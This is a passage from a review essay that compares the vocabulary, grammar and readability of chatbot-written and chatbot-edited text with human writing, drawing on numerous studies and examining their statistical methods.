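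The task also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from the model's. Kendro and colleagues cite one study that found lower diversity in ChatGPT's poetry and another that found it in academic articles. The DeepSeek research papers showed higher diversity, but they came from different models and a more elaborate writing system. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* found that some models, notably several from Anthropic, were close to human texts in windowed TTR at both temperatures. Averaging across chatbots would hide such differences between developers.

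### Variety within a text and across a collection

Like a self-trained model, a chatbot may avoid repetition within each text and still reuse the same words across texts. When all the texts have the same length, the two kinds of variety are related by a simple formula:

TTR of the whole collection = average TTR of one text / average number of texts in which each word type appears

Suppose we have 100 essays by people and 100 by a chatbot, each 300 words long. Each human essay has 150 different words, and each word type appears in five of the human essays on average, so the human collection has 100 × 150 / 5 = 3,000 types. Each chatbot essay has 180 different words, but each type appears in nine of the chatbot essays on average, so the chatbot collection has only 2,000 types. The chatbot's TTR is higher within an essay (0.60 against 0.50) but lower across the collection (0.067 against 0.10).

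Real collections show a large difference in the same direction. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million tokens from various models with eight million tokens of human text. The machine half had 46,260 different words and the human half 122,758. The two halves are the same size, so length cannot explain the gap. The models also repeated more phrases. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in their half and 870 times in the human half.

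Massaro's figures for word sequences can be compared with those of Li, Gu and colleagues, who counted sequences within single papers. Each number in the table is the share of sequences that are distinct.

| Sequence | Human, one paper | Model, one paper | Human, 8 million tokens | Models, 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Two words | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
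| Three words | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The models use a more varied vocabulary than humans in every row within a paper, and a less varied one in every row across the large collection. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, so the table does not isolate the effect of pooling. Massaro also sampled the human texts at random instead of matching them to the machine texts by subject. If the human half covers more subjects, that alone would give it a larger vocabulary.

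Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* by measuring the same material at both levels. They told Llama 3 to paraphrase eight collections of human texts, including forum answers, encyclopedia passages and scientific papers, and to keep the meaning and a similar length. They added a ninth collection in which people and ChatGPT had answered the same questions. The machine texts had a higher TTR within documents in all nine collections.

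Length explains some of this, but probably not all. In four of the eight paraphrased collections, the machine texts were about 15 to 21 per cent shorter than the originals. If b is 0.3, that would raise their TTR by about 5 to 7 per cent. In the other four, the lengths differed by at most about 4 per cent.

Huang and colleagues ranked the words in each collection by frequency and measured how fast frequency fell with rank. Beyond the 2,000 most common words, it fell faster in the machine version of every collection. In the forum answers, the word ranked 20,000th was about 44 times rarer than the one ranked 2,000th in the human texts, and about 71 times rarer in Llama's. Among the 2,000 most common words, usage was more even in the machine version of eight of the nine collections. Llama replaced some everyday words with more formal alternatives, such as "important" with "significant", and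 used fewer specialised or emotional words, such as "catalyzes" and "humiliated".

Huang and colleagues retested three of the collections at three temperatures and with two other models, and the pattern among the rare words held. Most of this evidence comes from paraphrases, which stay close to their source, so it applies more to rewriting than to original writing. The ChatGPT answers were not paraphrases, but they show the same thinner tail of rare words.

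Research on meaning also points to less variety across texts. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of people who used AI in creative work and found a small but statistically significant tendency for different users' results to become more alike in meaning. People can therefore produce more similar ideas with AI even if each person's text repeats few words.

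A long text can repeat itself across its length, much as a collection of shorter texts can. Massaro also compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 "memoir" by ChatGPT, with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. At about 31,000 tokens each, the ChatGPT book had 2,316 different words and the Adams excerpt had 4,666. Adams was an accomplished stylist, so the comparison favours the human side. Still, the ChatGPT book, which a human editor assembled from the model's responses, repeats itself in a way that windowed TTR would miss. The phrase "despite these challenges" appears 16 times, or about once every 2,000 words on average.

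## Which grammatical constructions chatbots overuse and underuse

Studies of chatbots' grammar seem to agree more than studies of their vocabulary. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found five that reported a difference in syntactic complexity between AI and human text. Four found the AI text more complex, and the fifth did not report the direction of the difference. Most of this research measures complexity by dependency distance.

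Mean dependency distance combines many kinds of links, though. Two studies in the survey, including one of those four, measured coordination separately and found shorter links between the joined items in AI text. One of the two also found much longer links to punctuation marks, so a higher mean distance could partly reflect where a model puts its commas.

Several studies in the survey also found more nouns, determiners, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions, and fewer adverbs, in AI text than in human text. Terčon and Dobrovoljc connect this with a formal, impersonal style built on noun phrases, which is closer to research articles than to conversation, where complexity comes mainly from clauses.

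### Construction rates in GPT-4o and Llama 3

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, counted constructions in much more detail. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of several thousand human texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film scripts. They gave the first passage to a model, had it write about 500 more words, and compared the result with the second human passage. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. Software then counted 66 of Biber's features.

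| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human = 1) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Humming a tune, the cook left" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| Relative clause with "that" as its subject | "the cook that washed the plates" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "pots and pans" | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Agentless passive | "the plates were washed" | about 0.5 | – |

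The effect size is the average difference between paired human and model passages, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Nominalisations have a lower ratio than relative clauses but a larger effect size, so GPT-4o overused them more consistently from text to text.

The second construction is a relative clause, as in "the dog that bit me". The feature list in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) shows this, and it comes from the same counting software that Reinhart and colleagues used. They call the construction "'that' clauses as subjects", which misleadingly suggests sentences such as "That the cook left surprised us". Terčon and Dobrovoljc repeat the label in their survey.

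The instruction-tuned Llama models shared the main preferences. The tuned models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. Only the tuned models received an instruction to match the style of the passage, but that should have made them more like the human writers, so it probably didn't cause the gap.

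Some preferences depended on the model family. The GPT-4o models joined clauses with words like "and" less often than humans did, while every version of Llama 3 did so more often. Downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", showed the opposite pattern. Averaging the two families could therefore give a near-human rate for either feature, even though neither family has one.

### How opposite changes cancel

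In a combined count, a model's overuse of participial clauses can offset its underuse of passives. Suppose human text contains 2 present participial clauses and 17 agentless passives per 1,000 words (invented rates). Applying GPT-4o's ratios gives 10.6 participial clauses and 8.5 passives. The total rises only from 19 to 19.1, although participial clauses are about five times as common and passives half as common.

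Tree measures can miss the same exchange, as two invented sentences show:

The cook washed the old plates, humming a tune.

The plates were washed in a deep copper sink.

Both sentences have nine words. If the parser links a preposition to the verb and its noun to the preposition, as spaCy's English parser does, both trees are three links deep and have a mean dependency distance of 1.88. Only a count of constructions distinguishes the participial clause from the agentless passive.

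Composite scores that add up weighted features can also miss differences in how those features combine, even with the best weights. Reinhart and colleagues' random forest classifiers, which can use combinations of features, typically told human text from a given model's text with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. Their simpler classifiers, which used weighted sums, did about as well on the instruction-tuned models but reached only about 75 per cent on the base Llama models. Readability formulas are usually weighted sums too, so they can miss the same kind of difference.

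### Tree depth across eleven models

Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, relied mainly on summary measures. They analysed RAID, a collection for testing AI detectors that covers eight domains: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit, reviews and Wikipedia. Eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, wrote counterparts to the human texts. Each model either drew the next word at random or always took the most likely one, and some also ran with a repetition penalty.

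Zanotto and Aroyehun conclude that human texts tend to have simpler syntax. The pooled averages support this, with a mean tree depth of 6.83 for human texts and 7.51 for machine texts. But the result depends heavily on the decoding method used to select each word from the models' predictions.

| Source | Words per sentence | TTR | Tree depth | Dependency distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23.5 | 0.64 | 6.83 | 2.41 |
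| GPT-4, random sampling | 19.1 | 0.65 | 6.56 | 2.44 |
| Llama 2 Chat, random sampling | 23.1 | 0.58 | 7.05 | 2.48 |
| GPT-2, random sampling | 22.5 | 0.58 | 6.76 | 2.56 |
| GPT-2, random sampling with penalty | 26.9 | 0.78 | 7.37 | 2.55 |
| GPT-2, likeliest word, no penalty | 79.6 | 0.10 | 16.59 | 5.15 |
| MPT, random sampling | 21.0 | 0.57 | 6.53 | 2.48 |
| MPT, random sampling with penalty | 47.1 | 1.00 | 7.79 | 3.53 |

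With random sampling and no penalty, the eleven models have an average tree depth of 6.73, slightly below the human figure. Eight produce shallower trees than the human texts, and only the chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and MPT produce deeper ones. The pooled result therefore cannot support a general claim that AI text is more complex. Nor does this prove that the models' grammar was simpler, because all eleven wrote shorter sentences than the humans, and shorter sentences tend to have shallower trees.

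GPT-2's depth of 16.59 probably reflects repetitive loops rather than elaborate grammar, since its TTR was 0.10 and its sentences ran to 80 words. The base versions of Mistral and MPT showed the same pattern less strongly. At the other extreme, MPT with the penalty had a TTR of 1.00, so it almost never reused a word in texts averaging 246 words.

A repetition penalty may have raised several averages in Liu's self-training experiment. In the GPT-2 rows, the penalty alone made a larger GPT-2's sentences 20 per cent longer and its trees 9 per cent deeper, and raised its TTR from 0.58 to 0.78. The penalty can therefore move all these averages in the direction Liu reported, even without self-training, though this doesn't explain a rise from one generation to the next.

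Zanotto and Aroyehun also report that human writing varies more than machine writing. For each source, they averaged the linguistic measures, calculated how far each text lay from that average, and took the standard deviation of the distances. They don't mention putting the measures on a common scale first, and without that step text length would dominate the score. The published standard errors imply that length varied by about 320 words in the human texts and 94 in GPT-4's, while tree depth varied by about 2.0 and 1.3 links. Human texts therefore vary more than GPT-4's in tree depth as well, but the overall score may mostly reflect variation in length. When they represented style with a neural network instead, the chat models varied about as much as the humans.

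### Regenerated articles: the average and the spread

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, studied the spread of scores as well as their averages. They gave several Llama and Mistral models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article and asked them to write the rest. For ELI5, a forum where people request simple explanations, they supplied only the question's title. They compared the new texts with the originals on five measures, including readability and the depth of phrase-structure trees, which show how phrases nest inside larger phrases.

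In the summary of Llama's results, the spread narrowed in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and domain, while the average rose in eight, fell in three and barely changed in four. Readability is an example of how much an average can miss. The table gives the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of American schooling a reader needs.

| Texts | Mean grade | Median grade | Standard deviation |
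|---|---|---|---|
| Human news | 12.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| News by Llama 2 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| News by Llama 3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Human Wikipedia | 10.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia by Llama 2 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news articles had almost the same mean readability grade as the human ones, but their median was one grade higher and their spread was about a quarter as large. Part of the human spread may come from faulty text, because Ju and colleagues calculated readability before cleaning the articles. The spread also narrowed for Wikipedia, but by less.

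The direction of the change also depended on the domain. Llama's text had a higher grade level than human text on Wikipedia and a lower one on ELI5. Ju and colleagues suggest that the models make simple genres simpler and demanding ones more demanding. Averaging the two domains would partly hide both changes.

Even within news, Ju and colleagues found that trees became deeper while the Yngve score fell. This score counts the left branches on the path from the top of the tree to each word, so it is high for sentences that put heavy material early, such as "That the cook had left before dinner surprised the guests". Llama's news sentences therefore had more nesting but placed more of it towards the end. Trailing participial clauses, such as "humming a tune" in "The cook left, humming a tune", may explain this pattern, but Ju and colleagues did not count them.

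### Results by genre, model and decoding method

In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the same RAID texts as Zanotto and Aroyehun but counted 67 of Biber's features. Nominalisations and relative clauses with "that" as their subject were again among the most overused, especially in chat models. The models in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment had a human passage to imitate, while those in RAID had only a prompt based on a title, so these preferences don't depend on one kind of prompt.

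All eleven models overused relative clauses like the one in "the dog that bit me". As a group, they underused the kinds in "the man who Sally likes" and "the manner in which he was told". A total for all relative clauses would hide this difference. The five most underused features were rare even in human text, each occurring 0.2 to 1.2 times per 1,000 words.

Type-token ratio (TTR) was the most useful feature for telling human and machine texts apart, even though it was about the same in both on average. Zanotto and Aroyehun's figures for the same texts show how this can happen. Averaged over all models and settings, the machine TTR was 0.65, almost the same as the human 0.64, but it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 when it got stuck in loops to 1.00 for MPT with the penalty. The human texts clustered near the average, so an unusually high or low value was a sign of machine text.

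Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that genre influences style more than the source does, and that the choice of model usually matters more than the decoding method. They averaged the features for each combination of genre and source, then plotted the averages on two axes that captured as much of the variation as possible. A model's news writing tended to lie closer to human news than to its own poetry. The clustering on the plot supports these conclusions, but it does not measure how much of the variation each factor explains.

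They note exceptions to the second conclusion for GPT-2, MPT and Mistral, and these can be large. The base version of Mistral had a tree depth of 6.52 with random sampling and 10.94 when it always took the most likely word, while Llama 2 Chat stayed between 7.05 and 7.09 under all four decoding methods. It is therefore fairly safe to compare results across decoding methods for chat models, but not for older base models.

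Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also found no systematic effect of temperature when 16 models continued human texts. They scored the continuations on six dimensions of style that Biber had derived from groups of features that tend to occur together. They also combined the six into one number:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

Here each b is a model's average shift on one dimension, relative to the normal variation between two halves of a human text. Squaring prevents a positive shift on one dimension from cancelling a negative shift on another. Shifts in different texts can still cancel, because they are averaged before squaring. If fiction texts shifted by +2 on a dimension and an equal number of news texts shifted by −2, b would be zero.

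On the first two dimensions, the chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from an earlier completion version mainly in fiction, while press and academic texts stayed fairly stable. In English, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, which agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' results.

### Models released in 2026

All these feature counts cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is narrower. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 to 0.99 in papers from 2026. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues also had GPT-4o and two 2026 models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, write papers from real titles and abstracts, and the phrase was even more frequent in those.

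The phrase is still too rare to affect tree depth or mean sentence length much, but readers can notice it. Two experienced researchers, who did not know where each example came from, labelled as annoying about a tenth of the uses from 2026 and almost none of those from 2019.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on human or AI preferences between pairs of answers. In several public collections of such preferences, raters favoured answers with the construction. A rater comparing one pair of answers may like the contrast without seeing how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. Such training would also help explain why instruction-tuned models overuse certain constructions more than base models do, though nobody has tested this explanation on participial clauses.

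*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared human text with chats, code-related writing and essays from recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Text from many of the models had higher rates of linguistic features that make text hard to understand. The paper suggests that one cause may be heavy training on mathematics and coding, where communicating with people is not the main goal.

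Newer models also differ from one another. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the explanations AI detectors generated for attributing texts to particular developers described GPT models as hedging their claims and Gemini as using many adjectives and intensifiers. These descriptions are weak evidence about grammar because they come from other models, not from counts. Still, the description of Gemini suggests that the older finding of fewer adjectives in AI text may not apply to every current chatbot.

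### Does this literature report only aggregates?

Liu argues that reporting only aggregate measures is now standard in research on AI writing style. This criticism fits Zanotto and Aroyehun, whom Liu names, reasonably well. It also fits *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), which reduces syntactic diversity to the average distance between pairs of dependency trees. Ju and colleagues also use summary measures, but they report spread and separate their results by domain.

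The charge is wrong as a description of the whole field. Liu also cites Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey as an example, but 40 of its 44 studies examine grammar, and the survey lists results for word classes, word order and individual constructions. Another of Liu's examples is research on excess words, which counts each word separately. Liu's review of earlier work leaves out Reinhart and colleagues, who had already compared 66 features across six models.

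The feature counts don't support Liu's further argument that the familiar marks of AI writing are surface features that survive while constructions with more layers of grammar disappear, even in models without explicit self-training. The survey reports that discourse markers, dashes and expressions of uncertainty, all surface markers by Liu's definition, tend to be less frequent in AI text than in human text. GPT-4o's most overused constructions include relative clauses and participial clauses. Liu places relative and adverbial clauses at depth 2, and spaCy usually labels participial clauses as adverbial.

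GPT-4o's shortage of agentless passives probably has a different cause from the decline in Liu's GPT-2, although their similar size makes the passive seem to fit Liu's account better. Liu's models had no instruction tuning, and in Reinhart and colleagues' data the shortage of passives was much smaller in base models than in GPT-4o.

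## Text written by AI and text edited by AI

In most comparisons with human writing so far, a model wrote a new text from a title, a question or an opening passage. People more often ask chatbots to modify something they have already written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were of this kind.

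Shan and colleagues found that AI-generated text has a recognisable profile, with higher TTR and entropy than human text, and that AI-edited text does not share this profile.

The human texts were about 5,000 Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families wrote about 40,000 counterparts. Three of the larger models also each revised 980 of the human documents under 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this" and "Make this text flow more naturally". They received each instruction three times per document, with a request to change 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the text. This produced 273,420 edited texts (980 documents × 3 models × 31 instructions × 3 percentages).

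### Telling generated text from human text

Shan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability that a text is AI-generated:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄

Each x is a feature on a standard scale and each β is its weight. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the texts, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Each run used equal numbers of human and generated texts, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

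| Generated texts compared with human ones | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All eight models, all five domains | 91.7 |
| One domain at a time | 92.6–95.8 |
| One model at a time, except GPT-OSS-120B | 92.5–99.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (separate test) | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (separate test) | 78.6 |

Two familiar measures, entropy and TTR, summarise generated text rather well. On average, the generated texts scored one standard deviation above the human mean on entropy and two above it on TTR. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a single cut-off would classify 69 per cent of texts correctly on entropy and 84 per cent on TTR.

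The lower accuracy for the two proprietary models suggests that newer models write more like people, but the design of the smaller tests may also have contributed. When Shan and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 prompts at the original temperature, accuracy was 80.7 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent in the main experiment. They warn against comparing the two figures directly. A smaller sample alone would be unlikely to lower a fourteen-feature classifier's accuracy by 17 points, so something else about the rerun probably differed.

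### Permutation importance and stability

Permutation importance measures how much a classifier depends on one feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's values among the texts and records how far accuracy falls. Shan and colleagues describe a version that shuffles the feature in the training data, retrains the classifier and tests it on untouched texts. Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that retraining lowers the scores of correlated features, because each can partly stand in for the other.

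Some of the published scores look too large to have come from retraining the classifier without each feature. Among the shortest quarter of the texts, the classifier was 93.0 per cent accurate and TTR had an importance of 44.9 points. A classifier retrained on the other thirteen features, including entropy, would therefore have been only 48 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. The scores seem more likely to have come from shuffling each feature's values and reusing the original classifier. Hooker and Mentch show that in linear regression, importance measured this way depends on the square of the feature's weight. It indicates how heavily a classifier relies on a feature, but is a poor guide to how accurate the classifier could be without it.

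To find features that matter everywhere, Shan and colleagues calculated importance in 14 conditions: all texts together, each of the five domains, and each of the eight models. The stability score of a feature is

s = μ / σ

where μ is its mean importance over the conditions and σ the standard deviation. A ratio like this can reward a trivial feature for being steadily trivial. A mean of 1 point with a deviation of 0.25 scores 4, while a mean of 20 with a deviation of 10 scores 2. Shan and colleagues therefore plot the score against mean importance. Entropy and TTR lead on both. TTR ranks among the five most important features in 13 of the 14 conditions, and entropy in 12.

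The individual conditions vary more than those counts suggest. The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of them. Lexical density is the share of tokens that are content words, and burstiness is the standard deviation of a text's word frequencies divided by their mean.

| Feature | Abstracts | Reddit answers | WikiHow | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
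| TTR | 29 | 9 | 4 | 41 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Lexical density | 1 | 32 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Burstiness | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Type-token ratio (TTR) was the most important feature for GPT-OSS-20B but irrelevant for the larger GPT-OSS model. Lexical density scored only 5.6 points across all texts combined, which hides its dominance in Reddit answers and WikiHow guides. The median correlation between pairs of conditions in how they ranked all fourteen features was 0.43.

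All eight single-model comparisons also used the same human texts, so an oddity in those texts would look like a stable property of AI writing. For the two proprietary models, TTR ranked first and fourth, but entropy was not among the top five for either. The two-feature summary may already fit newer models less well.

### Does length explain the profile?

Text length may be an oddity in this comparison. Shan and colleagues calculated TTR over whole passages, without a window. Their Wikipedia and WikiHow texts were full web pages, while the models stopped at 1,024 tokens and often had instructions to write about 200 to 300 words.

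The paper gives no average document lengths, but *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023), the source of four of the five sets of human texts, reports the average number of different words per document. Human Wikipedia articles averaged 334 and ChatGPT's versions 158. If vocabulary grew with length as it did in the exam essays by Kendro and colleagues' volunteers (b of about 0.28), the human articles were nearly three times as long, and cutting them to ChatGPT's length would raise their TTR by about a third. For abstracts the averages were 128 and 121, so length should matter much less. ChatGPT was not one of the eight models, but it answered the same kinds of prompt.

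Shan and colleagues tried to balance the Wikipedia sample by taking half the articles from short prompts and half from long ones. Those prompts differ mainly in the article's title, so this balances title length but not necessarily article length.

Their later checks are more useful. Removing word count and sentence count from the classifier lowered its accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent, but TTR and entropy themselves vary with length. Dropping the longest tenth of the texts also made almost no difference. In the best check, they divided the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier within each. Accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 per cent, and TTR was the most important feature in every group. Texts in the same group can still differ in length, but not by enough to explain these results.

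Shortening a text tends to raise its TTR and lower its entropy, so a difference in length alone cannot explain why the generated texts score higher on both. If the generated texts were shorter, the comparison overstates the difference in TTR and understates the difference in entropy. Texts that repeat words less at the same length would be expected to score higher on both, so the two features may mostly measure the same property.

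### What editing does to the same features

The edited texts had a slightly higher TTR than their human sources (d = +0.24) and a lower entropy (d = −0.28). Here d is again an effect size for paired texts, so it is not on the same scale as the one and two standard deviations for generated text, which are based on the spread among human texts.

Shortening a text raises its TTR and lowers its entropy, and most kinds of editing shortened the texts. The table lists the kinds of editing from the largest reduction in word count to the largest increase.

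| Type of editing | Word count (d) | TTR (d) | Entropy (d) | Lexical density (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 | +0.41 |
| Clarity | −0.47 | +0.66 | −0.17 | +0.45 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.42 | +0.62 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Fluency | −0.41 | +0.64 | −0.08 | +0.38 |
| Structure | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| Tone | −0.27 | +0.49 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Grammar | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
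| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 | +0.30 |

Fewer words probably explain much of what looks like an editing style. Across the eight types, the change in word count has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the change in entropy and −0.95 with the change in TTR. Maximum tree depth also follows length, falling most under concision (−0.61) and rising only when the models added detail (+0.14).

But length does not explain everything. Edits to tone shortened the texts but still raised entropy slightly. Edited abstracts became longer (+0.50), which should have lowered their TTR, yet TTR rose (+0.39) along with entropy (+0.69), as in generated text. The abstracts may be a special case, because the sample generation prompt that Shan and colleagues print for this domain contains the human abstract and an instruction to rephrase it. Some of the "generated" abstracts were therefore also rewrites.

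The average over the three editing models also hides that they changed entropy in different directions. GPT-OSS-120B raised entropy (+0.44) while leaving word count almost unchanged (+0.02), and the other two models lowered entropy. Because length stayed nearly constant, the rise reflects a change in how the text distributes its words.

Newer models seem to have a clearer effect on vocabulary. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives. MTLD, which depends less on text length than plain TTR does, rose by an average of 53 per cent when the prompt asked only for an improvement, and still rose by 35 per cent when it asked the models to preserve the author's voice. The small average effect on TTR that Shan and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how current chatbots change the vocabulary of a personal story.

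### The conflicting figures for lexical density

Shan and colleagues report that the strongest effect of editing is a fall in lexical density (d = −3.10), meaning that edited texts contain a smaller share of content words. This contradicts their own breakdown, in which lexical density rose in seven of the eight types of editing and was almost unchanged in the eighth. It also rose in four of the five domains, most in Reddit answers (+1.04), and fell in Wikipedia articles (−0.56).

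A different formula for d could change the size of an effect but not its sign. The overall change is a weighted average of the changes within each type, so it cannot be strongly negative when nearly all of those changes are positive. At least one set of figures must be wrong or incorrectly described in the paper.

The breakdown looks more credible. In the narratives that van Nuenen studied, the share of function words fell by 8.4 per cent, which suggests more content words. The share fell for all three models.

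If the breakdown is right, editing usually raises lexical density modestly, but TTR changed more than density in seven of the eight types of editing. The figures behind the claim that editing leaves a distinctive trace in lexical density need to be recalculated before anyone builds a detector on it.

### Why the summary does not transfer

Shan and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for each pair of categories, so the evidence that generated and edited text differ does not depend only on that disputed figure. They compared these classifiers with EditLens, a detector by Thai and colleagues that estimates the amount of editing directly from the words. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a detector ranks a random text from one category above a random text from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

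| Comparison | Fourteen features | EditLens, Llama version |
|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

An AUC of 0.80 is less useful in practice than it may sound. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human texts, the fourteen features caught 91 per cent of generated texts but only 34 per cent of edited ones. At the threshold chosen for the best accuracy, they caught about 87 per cent of edited texts, but accuracy was only 72.5 per cent, which implies that they also flagged roughly two in five human texts.

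EditLens can use word choices that the stylometric features discard. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times. Replacing "also" with "additionally" barely changes TTR or entropy, but a detector trained on the words themselves can learn that edited texts use such words more often.

An edited text can resemble human writing in general without staying close to its own source. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten narrative to its original by comparing spelling patterns and word length. The match was correct for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent expected by chance.

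Pooling generated and edited texts as "AI text" would mix two different profiles in proportions the analyst may not have chosen. Suppose generation raises entropy by 1 standard deviation of human text and editing lowers it by 0.2 (an invented figure). An equal mixture would show an average rise of 0.4. A mixture with two edited texts for every generated one, roughly the balance of ChatGPT's writing requests, would show a rise of 0.2. With the proportions in Shan and colleagues' corpus, the average would be −0.05, and AI would seem to have no effect on entropy.

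### How much editing?

"Edited" can mean anything from proofreading to heavy rewriting. Shan and colleagues measured the amount of editing as the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. By this measure, 88 per cent of the edited texts had changed by at least 40 per cent, and only about 2 per cent had changed by 20 per cent or less. The averages therefore describe heavy rewriting far better than proofreading.

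Heavier editing brings some texts closer to the generated profile. The classifier trained only on human and generated text labelled 8.5 per cent of the most lightly edited texts as generated, and 32 per cent of those with an edit ratio between 60 and 80 per cent. Its error rate on the kinds of text it was built for was about 6 per cent, so the 32 per cent is well above its normal error. Shan and colleagues are right that most edited texts do not fit the generated profile, but they overstate their case when they say that editing does not move human writing towards it at all.

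*EditLens* reports similar results. Its Llama version placed 1 per cent of grammar corrections in its "generated" range, but 38 per cent of edits for clarity. The share also depended on the editing model. It was 40 per cent for edits by Llama and 12 per cent for edits by GPT-OSS-120B.

Comparisons between light and heavy edits can mislead if the two groups started from different drafts. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) avoids this by using 936 human drafts from the same corpus, each with a light, a medium and a heavy revision. Its detector, which relies on a language model's predictions, separated the original drafts from generated text with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC fell to 0.88 for revisions with edit ratios of 20 to 40 per cent, 0.82 for 40 to 60 per cent and 0.78 for 60 to 80 per cent.

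Texts with the same edit ratio may have been edited in very different ways. A ratio of 30 per cent can mean some new words in every sentence, or three rewritten paragraphs out of ten. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore scores editing word by word and separates its scope, meaning how much of the text the edits touch, from its intensity. It multiplies the two to get an overall magnitude, so broad, light editing and a few heavy changes can receive the same magnitude.

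## Published writing since ChatGPT: readability formulas and a composite score

Authors rarely disclose how much a chatbot contributed to a published article, so researchers look for its influence by comparing large collections of texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some use readability formulas, whose parts can cancel each other out. One group instead combined the variances of five measures into a composite score, but those variances mostly rise and fall together.

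### How the Flesch score adds up

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read from features that a computer can count. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means easier text. Scores between 30 and 50 count as difficult, and scores below 30 as very difficult.

If an editor shortens the average sentence in a report from 25 words to 20, but the average word grows from 1.70 syllables to 1.80, the reading ease score falls from 37.6 to 34.3, which rates the text as harder. The shorter sentences add about 5.1 points and the longer words subtract about 8.5. If the average word had grown only to 1.76 syllables, the score would have stayed at 37.6. Like T-unit length, reading ease is an omnibus measure, because different combinations of its parts can give the same result.

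The Gunning fog index works in a similar way, but a higher value means harder text:

fog = 0.4 × (words / sentences + 100 × complex words / words)

Complex words are those with three or more syllables. Yasseri, Kornai and Kertész (2012), in *A practical approach to language complexity*, used the index to compare Simple English Wikipedia, whose editors are asked to use plain language, with the main English edition. The simple edition scored 10.8 and the main one 15.8. Sentences averaged 17.0 words in the simple edition and 25.2 in the main one, which accounts for about 3.3 of the 5 points if the index used the same sentence counts. The remaining difference implies that complex words made up about 10 per cent of the simple edition and 14 per cent of the main one. The total is a fair summary here because the main edition has both longer sentences and a higher share of complex words.

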